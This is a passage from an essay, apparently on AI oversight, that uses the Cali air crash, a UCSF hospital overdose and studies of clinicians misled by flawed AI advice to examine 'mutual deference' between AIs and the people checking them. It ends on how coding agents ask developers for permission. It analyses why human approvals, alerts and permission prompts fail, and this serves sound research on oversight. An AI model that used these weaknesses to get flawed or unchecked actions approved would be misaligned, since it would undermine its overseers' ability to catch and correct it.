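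The controller gave the second account after a pointed question and already knew how the flight had ended, so hindsight may have made the memory more definite. But the account fits the recording, in which the controller never directly answered the captain's question. The controller also had a harmless explanation, which was that the captain had perhaps forgotten to report passing Tulua. A distance of 37 miles from Cali was consistent with an aircraft on course in the valley, because it did not show the aircraft's direction from Cali.

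Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the controller. The Flight Safety Foundation judged both "affirmative" answers wrong, and attributed five of the 25 major errors it counted to air traffic control, 18 to the crew and two to design. Aeronautica Civil considered the captain's first readback technically correct, because it included the instruction to report Tulua, and concluded that the controller neither caused nor contributed to the accident. The controller worked under the agency's own rules, which is a reason for some caution about its conclusion, but its arguments were substantial. The controller had no radar and no training in how to draw out a confused crew, and would have found it very difficult to challenge an airline captain in any language.

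The NTSB took a position between these two. It did not blame the controller, but thought that better communication could have revealed how confused the pilots were, and perhaps allowed the controller to help them.

### How well the accident fits mutual deference

The crew and the controller each seem to have relied on the other for a check that neither was making. Aeronautica Civil concluded that both pilots wrongly assumed the controller could help keep them clear of the mountains. Most of their experience was in the United States, where controllers usually have radar and software that warns of aircraft descending towards high ground. The controller expected any crew arriving from the north to know about the mountains and to ask for help if they needed it. This crew asked for no help and sounded confident on the radio. The controller seemed confident too, so each side had a reason not to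 worry.

The evidence about the crew is weaker. Neither pilot survived, so what they assumed about the controller has to be inferred from what they said on the radio. *American Airlines Flight 965, N651AA*, a later account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, says it was unclear whether the crew realised that the controller had no radar. The airline's guide to Latin America had warned pilots that radar coverage might be limited or absent.

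The controller's account fits the definition less well. The controller doubted the plan but could not express those doubts, which is closer to deference in action than to deference in belief. The controller also had no independent way to locate the aircraft, so even a much more suspicious controller would have had to rely on the crew's answers.

Another difference is that the controller never approved the course the aircraft flew. The captain asked for Rozo, and nobody mentioned Romeo on the radio. However carefully the controller considered the request, they could not have learned from it which R beacon a pilot was about to select. Refusing the request might still have prevented the accident by giving the crew a reason not to enter Rozo.

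For the last two and a half minutes of the flight, the pilots knew that something was wrong with their position and discussed it repeatedly. But their doubt did not lead them to take the obvious safe action, which was to stop descending and climb until they knew where they were.

The flight computer is the weakest part of the analogy with an AI and its overseers. It carried out the pilots' command without estimating whether the route was safe, so pressing the execute key could not make it more confident. To defer as an AI does in mutual deference, a computer would have had to detect that a turn towards Bogotá was odd for an aircraft landing at Cali, then discount this because a pilot had confirmed the turn. A computer that raised its doubt with the pilots instead might have saved the flight.

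### Haste, workload, language and the database

Haste explains the skipped checks better than mutual deference does. When the crew accepted the new runway, they were at about 19,100 feet and roughly 41 miles from it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a 757 would normally need about 60 miles to descend from that height, or 47 with its speedbrakes out, so the crew started the approach too high and too close. They also had to find the new chart, review it, reprogram the computer and recalculate their speeds and altitudes while talking to the controller.

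The captain had already changed the route once without waiting for the first officer's agreement before the controller offered the new runway. The Flight Safety Foundation attributed both quick entries to automatic behaviour, in which a practised skill becomes a habit that needs little conscious attention. Time pressure probably made an existing habit of acting before checking more dangerous.

Workload helps explain why the pilots took so long to notice the turn. The Flight Safety Foundation listed 27 tasks, some overlapping, that the pilots performed in the less than five minutes between accepting the runway and the crash. This matches the simulator finding that people monitor automation poorly mainly when they have other work to do. Language explains little about the wrong turn, but it helps explain why the pilots never heard the controller's doubts.

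Typing R led to Bogotá because of how the database was designed. If Rozo had been the first R on the list, the same unchecked entry would probably have taken the aircraft down the valley towards the runway, and nobody would have had a reason to notice that the pilots had skipped the confirmation. An organisation that judges its approval step by results can easily miss skipped checks, because most unchecked approvals turn out well.

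American Airlines took the database argument to court. CBS News' *Jury* reports that the airline and its insurers had paid $300 million to victims and families, and that American wanted Jeppesen and Honeywell, which made the flight computer, to pay part of it. The two companies replied that the pilots could have retrieved the beacon correctly but made an error. A US federal jury found the product defective, but assigned 75% of the responsibility to American, 17% to Jeppesen and 8% to Honeywell. These percentages divide legal responsibility, and don't measure how likely each change would have been to prevent the crash.

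Aeronautica Civil named four probable causes, all concerning the crew. The crew planned and flew the approach badly, did not abandon it, lost track of their position and the terrain, and did not go back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. The agency listed haste, the deployed speedbrakes, the deleted points and the mismatched names as contributing factors. Mutual deference is at most a further contributor. It helps explain why the descent continued despite two odd requests and a controller's doubts, but haste, habit and the database account for the wrong turn.

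### What changed afterwards

Boeing had already written software that kept the intermediate points on the map after a pilot chose a direct route, but the accident aircraft did not have it and no rule required it. Aeronautica Civil and the NTSB both urged the FAA to require this feature on all aircraft with flight management computers, and to have the computers' displays match the paper charts as closely as possible. The NTSB also wanted pilots warned about beacons with shared identifiers, having found 28 outside the United States identified only by the letter R. The FAA attributed the accident almost entirely to crew error and saw no design flaw, so it did not order any changes to the 757 through an airworthiness directive, its tool for correcting unsafe designs.

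Jeppesen had begun to add coloured terrain to its charts before the accident, but had not yet converted the chart of the Cali area. The chart for runway 19 did not qualify under the company's criteria, which considered only high ground within six miles of the airport. Both sets of investigators asked for terrain on all approach and navigation charts, and modern charts now show it in colour. The NTSB also recommended that charts state prominently when an airport has no radar, which would have countered the crew's apparent assumption about the controller. It proposed a programme to improve controllers' English and their ability to help a confused crew.

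Some of the recommendations concerned the last 13 seconds. An initial NTSB study suggested that the aircraft might have cleared the ridge if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes one second after starting to pull up, but according to the FAA, investigators could not settle the question. They asked for better escape procedures and for speedbrakes that retract automatically, though the FAA concludes that crews mainly needed an earlier warning.

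The most important change was therefore to the terrain warning. Newer systems compare the aircraft's position and direction with a stored map of the terrain, so they can warn of a mountain ahead. American had ordered such a system for its fleet by October 1996, and the FAA later required terrain awareness systems on turbine-powered airliners in the United States. Many other countries did the same, and the FAA credits the systems with a significant fall in this type of accident worldwide. FlightGlobal reported a widespread belief that such a system could have prevented the Cali crash.

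Unlike a second "affirmative", the warning is an independent check, because it does not depend on which route the pilots have confirmed or what the controller has approved. It does need the aircraft's correct position, which some systems take from the flight management computer, so an error in that position could affect both the warning and the navigation.

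## The antibiotic overdose at a San Francisco hospital in 2013

In 2013 a 16-year-old patient at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) swallowed about 39 tablets of an antibiotic when the correct dose was one. A doctor ordered the tablets, a pharmacist approved the order, a robot picked them, and a nurse scanned a barcode before giving them to the patient. Unlike the flight computer at Cali, which could not detect that a turn was odd, the hospital's software detected the overdose. It warned the doctor and then the pharmacist, and both dismissed the warning.

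Robert Wachter, who led hospital medicine at UCSF, centred his book *The Digital Doctor* on the case and confirmed the basic figures in a UCSF interview, *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015). He spoke to everyone involved, but they already knew how the case had ended, so hindsight may have affected their accounts of what they had been thinking.

According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), the boy had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic disease, and had come in for a routine colonoscopy. After the overdose he became anxious and mildly confused, and felt numb all over. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that hours after taking the tablets he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. Wachter said in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety,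 and Lean in Healthcare* (2015) that the boy survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

### How one tablet became 39

At home the boy took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. The doctor's first order was correct, but the computer had calculated an exact dose that did not match a whole tablet, so hospital policy required the pharmacist to ask for a rounded figure. Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, writes that the pharmacist asked the doctor to change the entry to 160 milligrams, or one tablet.

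The doctor typed 160, but the unit on the screen was milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight. The result was 38½ tablets, which different accounts round to 38 or 39. This mistake makes the number of tablets equal the patient's weight in kilograms, which implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kilograms. A heavier patient would have received an even larger overdose.

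Salber says the software defaulted to the unit last used, which came from the original order. Wachter says only that the doctor did not realise which unit the screen was showing. In either case, the screen showed the right number next to the wrong unit, so rereading the number would not have exposed the mistake. The doctor also had some reason to think the dose was settled, because the pharmacist had just specified it.

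### Two warnings dismissed

When the doctor signed the order, an overdose alert appeared, and the doctor clicked past it. Colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from the US government's patient-safety agency.

The order then went back to the pharmacist. The Digital Doctor's *The Pharmacist* explains that at UCSF, a pharmacist had to sign off on every drug order for the children's wards before it went to a nurse. The pharmacist was sharing a room the size of a camper van with three colleagues and dealing with alerts about other drugs. The overdose alert appeared again, and the pharmacist dismissed it too.

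The pharmacist had asked for 160 and got back an order with 160 in it, which may have been enough to make it look right. Mark Graban, who interviewed Wachter for Lean Blog after reading the book, recalled instead that the pharmacist knew the doctor was good and assumed the dose belonged to some new protocol. If so, the pharmacist saw how strange the dose was and explained it away. On either account, the doctor took the number from the pharmacist and the pharmacist accepted the order because it came from the doctor, much as an overseer and an AI rely on each other in mutual deference.

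Neither of them was unusually careless by the hospital's standards. Wachter reports in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that doctors at UCSF received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and pharmacists received 160,000. The pharmacists' total works out at one alert every 16 seconds, day and night. Reading each one for ten seconds would have taken them about 440 hours a month. In intensive care, the machines that track heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen produced another 2.5 million alerts a month. One nurse there told an interviewer that "silence" was how they would know to be scared about a patient.

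These totals count how often alerts appeared and do not show how often staff overrode them. A Harvard researcher quoted in KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* said that clinicians in general ignore between 49% and 96% of safety notifications.

Alert fatigue is the loss of sensitivity to warnings that comes from seeing too many of them, and software developers can develop it towards the permission prompts of coding agents. According to PSNet, the vast majority of alerts from ordering systems have no clinical importance, and clinicians should ignore them in most cases. A doctor who clicks past an alert without reading it therefore usually loses nothing, which makes any single dismissal hard to criticise. But the same habit removes the protection on the rare occasion when an alert matters, and at UCSF a warning about a 39-fold overdose looked much like the trivial ones.

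### The pharmacy robot

After the pharmacist approved the order, it went to a $7 million robot, which picked the drug and the number of tablets specified. The robot had no rule for stopping at an unusual quantity, because its designers had left that judgment to the earlier steps.

Wachter told Lean Blog that in the past a pharmacy technician would have poured the tablets out of a big jar, and would probably have stopped about halfway through to ask the pharmacist what was going on. RxToolKit's *The Evolution of Technology & Human Interaction*, a blog post from a pharmacy software company, quotes an account of the case, according to which the hospital had dropped a pharmacist's check of the robot's work because the robot was so accurate. That made sense if the check was only meant to catch the robot's mistakes, but anyone who saw 39 tablets for one patient might also have caught the doctor's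 mistake.

But the technician is hypothetical, and people do not always stop. PSNet describes a nurse who misread an order for 800 mg of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, as 8,000 mg. The correct dose needed four vials. The nurse collected 32 from three dispensing machines and needed extra bags to give it all. The patient died within minutes. Handling a huge amount of a drug gives a person a chance to notice an error, but someone already sure of the dose may treat the extra work as part of the job.

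### What the nurse saw, and what the scan confirmed

The nurse had been at UCSF for about ten months, her first job after nursing school, and was covering a ward she did not know. Unlike the doctor and the pharmacist, she could see the tablets, and she thought there were a lot of them. According to The World, she considered asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy. She scanned the first tablet instead, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in some research programme, then gave him the tablets.

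She also had reasons to think that others had already checked the dose. In Healthcare Informatics' *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (2015), Wachter says she assumed that any order reaching her had passed through a robust safety system, and that the scan removed her remaining doubt. He adds that she did not want to look stupid and did not feel she had permission to stop the process. The patient normally took one tablet and might have objected, but Salber writes that his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

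Barcode scanning confirms that the nurse has the right patient and the right drug and, as PSNet explains, ties what the nurse gives to the order in the computer. This catches a nurse who picks up the wrong packet or goes to the wrong bed, but it cannot catch a wrong order, because the scan is checked against that order. After the first tablet, which was the correct dose, the system indicated that 38 more were still due, and it would have recorded a mistake if the nurse had stopped there.

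The scan did give her some information. Suppose that, on seeing the tablets, she thought there was a 50% chance that the pharmacy had sent the wrong quantity, a 30% chance that the order was wrong, and a 20% chance that the boy really needed 39. A matching scan rules out the first explanation. The chance that he needed the tablets rises to 40%, which gave her some reason to feel reassured, but the chance that the order was wrong rises to 60%. Whatever the starting estimates, the scan makes a correct order and a mistaken one more likely in the same proportion, so the sensible response was to call the doctor.

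### Checking against an order and checking the order

The same limit applies to any confirmation that compares an action with an approved plan. In the customer database example, the AI could confirm after copying that every item on its list had arrived intact. The check would pass even with the invoices missing, because they were never on the list. In the formula for flawed plans that go ahead, such a check has a catch rate of zero for flaws in the plan itself. It can also lower someone else's catch rate, as the barcode scan did when it settled the nurse's doubts.

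Other hospitals have had similar failures. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a case in which a doctor ordered Lamictal, an epilepsy drug, but the pharmacy entered lamivudine, an HIV drug. The nurse verified the order and the barcode matched. The doctor found the error while comparing the patient's list of medicines with what the patient needed.

CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient who took digoxin, a heart drug. The patient's list of home medicines gave the right figure but no unit, and nobody checked the list when reconciling the patient's drugs. The dose was already ten times too high when a doctor at a rehabilitation centre entered the order, and the doctor preserved the error by correctly converting the dose from milligrams to micrograms. The pharmacist overrode a computer warning that the dose was above the daily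 maximum and did not call the doctor, although the centre's policy required it. A nurse copied the order accurately and gave ten times the intended dose. The doctor and the nurse both passed on exactly what they had received, so checking that their work matched the previous step would not have caught the error.

Checking the order requires information from outside it. The overdose alert at UCSF used such information by comparing the dose with a limit. The boy's usual dose at home would have worked just as well, as would calling the doctor to ask how many tablets the boy should take. Asking the doctor whether the order was for 160 might not have helped, because the doctor believed it was.

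### What the hospital did, and the trouble with stronger warnings

UCSF analysed the causes of the overdose and fired nobody. It also let Wachter publish the story, with the agreement of the staff and the boy's mother. Wachter told Healthcare Informatics that the hospital would probably have refused if the boy had died. Other hospitals may also refuse when a patient dies, so published accounts of such errors may under-represent the fatal ones.

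Wachter recommends reviewing the alerts one by one and removing those that everyone clicks past, because each needless alert makes staff less likely to read the next one. At Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, doctors missed a relevant warning among many superfluous ones, and a patient received a drug that set off a potentially lethal reaction. A team of clinicians then switched off the alerts they judged unnecessary. A doctor there told KFF Health News that this helped, but the work was still going on.

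PSNet reports that software developers have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear being liable if a patient is harmed without a warning. Some clinicians also want more warnings. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a national survey of Swiss physicians, one doctor who had restarted a colleague's mistaken opioid prescription wrote that an alert would have been very helpful.

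Another option is to make important warnings harder to dismiss. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried this with an alert that nearly blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic sold as Septra. Penn Medicine reports a four-fold improvement over the control group, but a review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had received one of the drugs late. None was harmed. A block that applied only to doses dozens of times the usual one should delay far fewer patients, because hardly anyone needs such a dose. It would have stopped the order at UCSF, but it would not stop a dose that was only double the correct one.

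Wachter told UCSF that patients are far safer with computers than without them, and he does not want hospitals to go back to paper. That can be true despite everything that went wrong in this case. The automated aid in Skitka's student experiment also helped on balance.

### A loop that formed despite warnings

The Hospitalist explains the overdose by saying that everyone trusted the electronic record. The nurse did, but the doctor and the pharmacist dismissed the software's alerts about the dose, which they had learned to distrust, and trusted each other and the order. Automation bias therefore explains only the last human step. It seems to have taken the strong form there, since the nurse saw the tablets and still followed the machine, whereas most people in the simulator experiments apparently never looked. But the nurse also feared looking stupid, and someone who gives the tablets for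 that reason may follow the machine while still having doubts.

The ordering software fits mutual deference better than the flight computer at Cali did, although it does not meet the condition that each party examines the plan less, since it checked the dose and correctly flagged it. Once the doctor and the pharmacist had clicked past the alert, the warning had no further effect. The robot and the barcode scanner worked from the approved order, just as they would have if the software had found nothing wrong. The software had no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but this is how deference in belief would look from outside.

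Software that deferred only in action would have dispensed the tablets but kept the warning attached to the order. When the nurse scanned the first tablet, the screen could have shown her that the dose was 39 times the usual one and that two people had dismissed an alert about it within seconds. She took it as a sign of safety that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and this record would have given her good reason to doubt that it was safe.

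The idea of corrigible AI relies on a transparent AI telling its overseer about its doubts, and the case also shows how this safeguard can fail. The hospital's software issued two warnings, but it had produced so many trivial ones before that the staff no longer read them. An overseer would probably also stop reading an AI's cautions if the AI attached one to every plan.

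## Doctors and fact-checkers given wrong AI advice

The nurse at UCSF gave 39 tablets partly because a computer had confirmed the dose. One case can't show how often clinicians follow a machine that is wrong, so researchers have given doctors AI advice with known errors and counted how many of the errors they accepted. Like the flight-simulator studies, these experiments test only one side of mutual deference, people's deference to machines.

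### Radiologists and a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment usually used as a benchmark. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms each and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings on breast images. They believed an AI was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

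| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did better than the others, but they still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. They averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. The group had only five people, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

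The gap between the last two columns overstates the harm because it includes any help the correct suggestions gave, as nobody rated the mammograms without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. A real product should make fewer errors, but the flight-simulator research suggests that people look less carefully when a system rarely fails.

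*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing comparison with clinicians working without AI. The study asked 259 US clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. A predictive model, not a language model, estimated the likelihood of each condition. For the conditions that the model mostly got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. This fall of 12 percentage points is much smaller than the gaps in the mammography study, but it measures only the harm from seeing the predictions.

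### Language models with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, had access to sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

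The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages appear to include the three cases where both groups had sound advice, so the drop on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. Some doctors also never looked at the advice; according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, about 70% consulted ChatGPT. Flawed advice still did considerable harm after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training reduced that harm.

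Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians by training and by experience with AI, though these exploratory comparisons were too small for firm conclusions. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among doctors, who train for longer. The drop was 9 points for clinicians who had used AI tools at work and 12 points for the others. Longer medical training may therefore protect people more than familiarity with AI does.

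Doctors may also be slow to learn from feedback that an AI is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had doctors treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into two groups, one supposedly more sensitive to a medicine than the other. The treatment results were enough to show that the groups responded equally, but the doctors struggled to learn this.

Doctors may also follow bad advice from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. In the game, by contrast, people deferred to an AI's advice but not to an expert's, so the label seems to matter in some tasks and not in others.

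### Why some studies find a small effect

In other studies, wrong advice did less damage. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Whether a doctor saw an AI assistant's suggestions during a consultation was random. The assistant produced suggestions even when they were hidden, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistakes without seeing its advice.

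The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. Doctors who saw the wrong suggestion gave a matching diagnosis 57% of the time, compared with 40% for doctors who did not see it. The adjusted difference of 17 points could be due to chance, with a confidence interval from 3 points lower with the suggestion to 37 points higher. The wrong suggestions may therefore have done no harm or a great deal. The study, which the assistant's maker co-authored, also found that doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62% without it.

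The results probably differ from those of the trial in Pakistan partly because the errors arose differently. Researchers who plant errors can put them in cases that doctors would otherwise get right, where bad advice can do the most harm. An AI's natural errors tend to occur in hard cases, which many doctors get wrong unaided. Planted errors are better for measuring whether people check the advice, but natural errors are better for estimating the harm a particular system adds.

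Time pressure is a weaker explanation. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, compared with about six in the Spanish consultations, yet they still did clearly worse when the AI's advice was wrong.

How much people defer to an AI also depends on the task. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists classifying skin images mostly relied on their own judgment rather than the AI's. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts this with its own pilot, in which participants, mainly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations about short primary-care cases. Specialists judging images in their own field can compare the AI's answer with their own opinion, but other overseers may not have one.

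Having people form their own judgment before they see the AI's advice can also help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both doctors and laypeople deferred more when they saw an AI's recommendation first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone before showing them a language model's answer with the texts it cited. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and the doctors changed only 23 of the 736 answers from right to wrong.

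That figure looks reassuring mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. In 48 cases the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of them. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited texts supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so doctors who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

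### Help for people who check AI answers

If people cannot check an AI's answers well on their own, another AI tool might help them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Online workers, who were not professional fact-checkers, judged whether sentences from the company's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

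Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people did better than the AI. The researchers showed different groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and compared each group's accuracy on these harder sentences with that of unassisted raters.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
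| --- | --- | --- |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

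Search results with quotations gave the best balance between helping raters when the AI was right and not misleading them when it was wrong. Raters who saw them, but not the AI's verdict, were correct 79.3% of the time when that verdict was right, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were correct about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but its mistakes misled them. The opposing arguments neither misled nor helped raters, perhaps because there was too much text to read.

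In the fact-checking experiment, showing confidence scores alongside the AI's verdicts did not stop raters from relying too much on the verdicts, even though the scores were fairly accurate and always low on these sentences. This raises doubts about a common proposal, which Dratsch mentioned to RSNA, that displaying an AI's confidence might reduce automation bias.

The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also saw evidence, but it came with an answer. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study had to work out for themselves what the quotations implied. This may be why evidence could mislead the doctors without making the raters' judgments worse. The quotations may also have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, so Jain and colleagues' experiment does not show that people can spot misleading evidence.

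Seeing an AI's reasoning can help experts more than it helped these raters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with GPT-4's help, given as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by 12 points over working alone, while the other two formats had no clear effect. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with the bare diagnosis or the reasoning, but 80% of the time with the list.

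A list resembles the way doctors normally weigh alternatives, so it may seem that the AI has already weighed them. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases in the list condition and four with reasoning, so the 80% and the 30% come from only a few cases, and not all the same ones. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that showing doctors a model's reasoning did not remove the effect of its biased answers. Reasoning probably helps most when readers know enough to find the faulty step.

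### Research that confirmed wrong answers

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise advanced AI systems that may know much more about a subject than their overseers do. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

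For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was, then saw GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test that answer.

The research questions did not help overall. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. Experts who reviewed the questions for GPT-4's wrong answers thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

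The 20 minutes of research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Many treated a failure to find contradictory evidence as confirmation, and one wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". The research helped somewhat, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but it did not give people enough reason to reject the wrong ones. Participants had also recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, so recording an opinion first offers little protection to someone who does not know the subject.

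Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people without it. On factual questions, people who exchanged fewer messages with the model did better. They may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This raises the team's score, but nobody checks the model's answers to questions the person can't answer, and the share of such questions grows as the questions get harder.

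### When the AI leaves the decision to the clinician

An AI could instead withhold answers that are likely to mislead people. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with a second group of clinicians. When the model's prediction was wrong, and in a few cases when it was right, the clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the filter was far better than a real one would be.

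When the predictions were hidden, clinicians gave unnecessary treatment no more often than they did without AI. But they failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI and 41% when they saw the wrong predictions. They seem to have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though all of them had confirmed before starting that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should decide for themselves. Another possible reason is that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily.

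This experiment comes closer to mutual deference than the others, because the AI explicitly left the decision to a person, who apparently treated that as evidence about the answer. The problem was much smaller among clinicians who had used AI tools before, but they were also older and more likely to be doctors, so their experience with AI may not be the reason.

### Human errors that follow the AI's

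An overseer's check is independent only if the overseer is as likely to be right when the AI is wrong as when the AI is right. Chanda and colleagues report counts that can be used to test this.

| | Doctors right before seeing the AI's answer | Doctors right afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right (644 answers) | 73% | 90% |
| AI wrong (92 answers) | 52% | 34% |

The first column shows that the doctors' checks were not independent of the AI even before they saw its answers. Some questions are hard for everyone, and doctors may have learned from the same textbooks and guidelines as the model. In the fact-checking study, unassisted raters also scored about 10 points lower on the sentences that the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's advice made the doctors' errors overlap more with its own, as their accuracy on the questions it got wrong fell from 52% to 34%.

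The doctors' final answers were right 83% of the time overall, but only about a third of the time when the AI was wrong. They might have rejected the AI's wrong answers slightly more often than that, since a doctor can reject one wrong answer and choose another. An AI that treated their approval as coming from a checker who is right 83% of the time would greatly overestimate how much it had learned.

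One remedy is to record the overseer's judgment before showing them the AI's, and to investigate any disagreement. In Chanda and colleagues' study, this would have flagged all 48 cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, including the 17 where the doctor later switched to the AI's answer. It would also have flagged 171 cases where the AI was right and the doctor was wrong, so someone would have had to investigate between four and five disagreements for each AI error found.

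Jain and colleagues combined the AI's verdicts with people's partly independent judgment. They accepted the AI's verdict where it was confident, and elsewhere used the majority vote of raters who saw the quotations but not the verdict. This method was right 91.3% of the time, more often than the AI alone. In later experiments with more practised raters, however, the quotations no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full output made them less accurate than people working alone.

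Neither method can catch a mistake that the person and the AI both make independently. The Spanish doctors who made the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant without seeing its answer would not have disagreed with it. The assistant's only information came from the conversation, so if the doctor didn't ask about an important symptom, both could miss it.

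## Developers approving the actions of coding agents

The doctors in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes for each case. Developers who supervise coding agents may have to approve or refuse dozens or hundreds of actions a day, often in the middle of other work. A coding agent is a language model that can edit a project's files, run commands and use the internet, often after waiting for a developer's permission.

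### How a coding agent asks permission

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has several levels of supervision. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, in manual mode the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The developer sees the proposed action and approves or refuses it. Developers can also write rules that allow certain commands in advance, or switch to a "bypass" mode that removes nearly all the prompts. In plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes a plan, and normally cannot edit the code until the developer approves the plan.

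OpenAI's agent, Codex, asks for approval less often because it works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act freely, and needs approval only for actions outside the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

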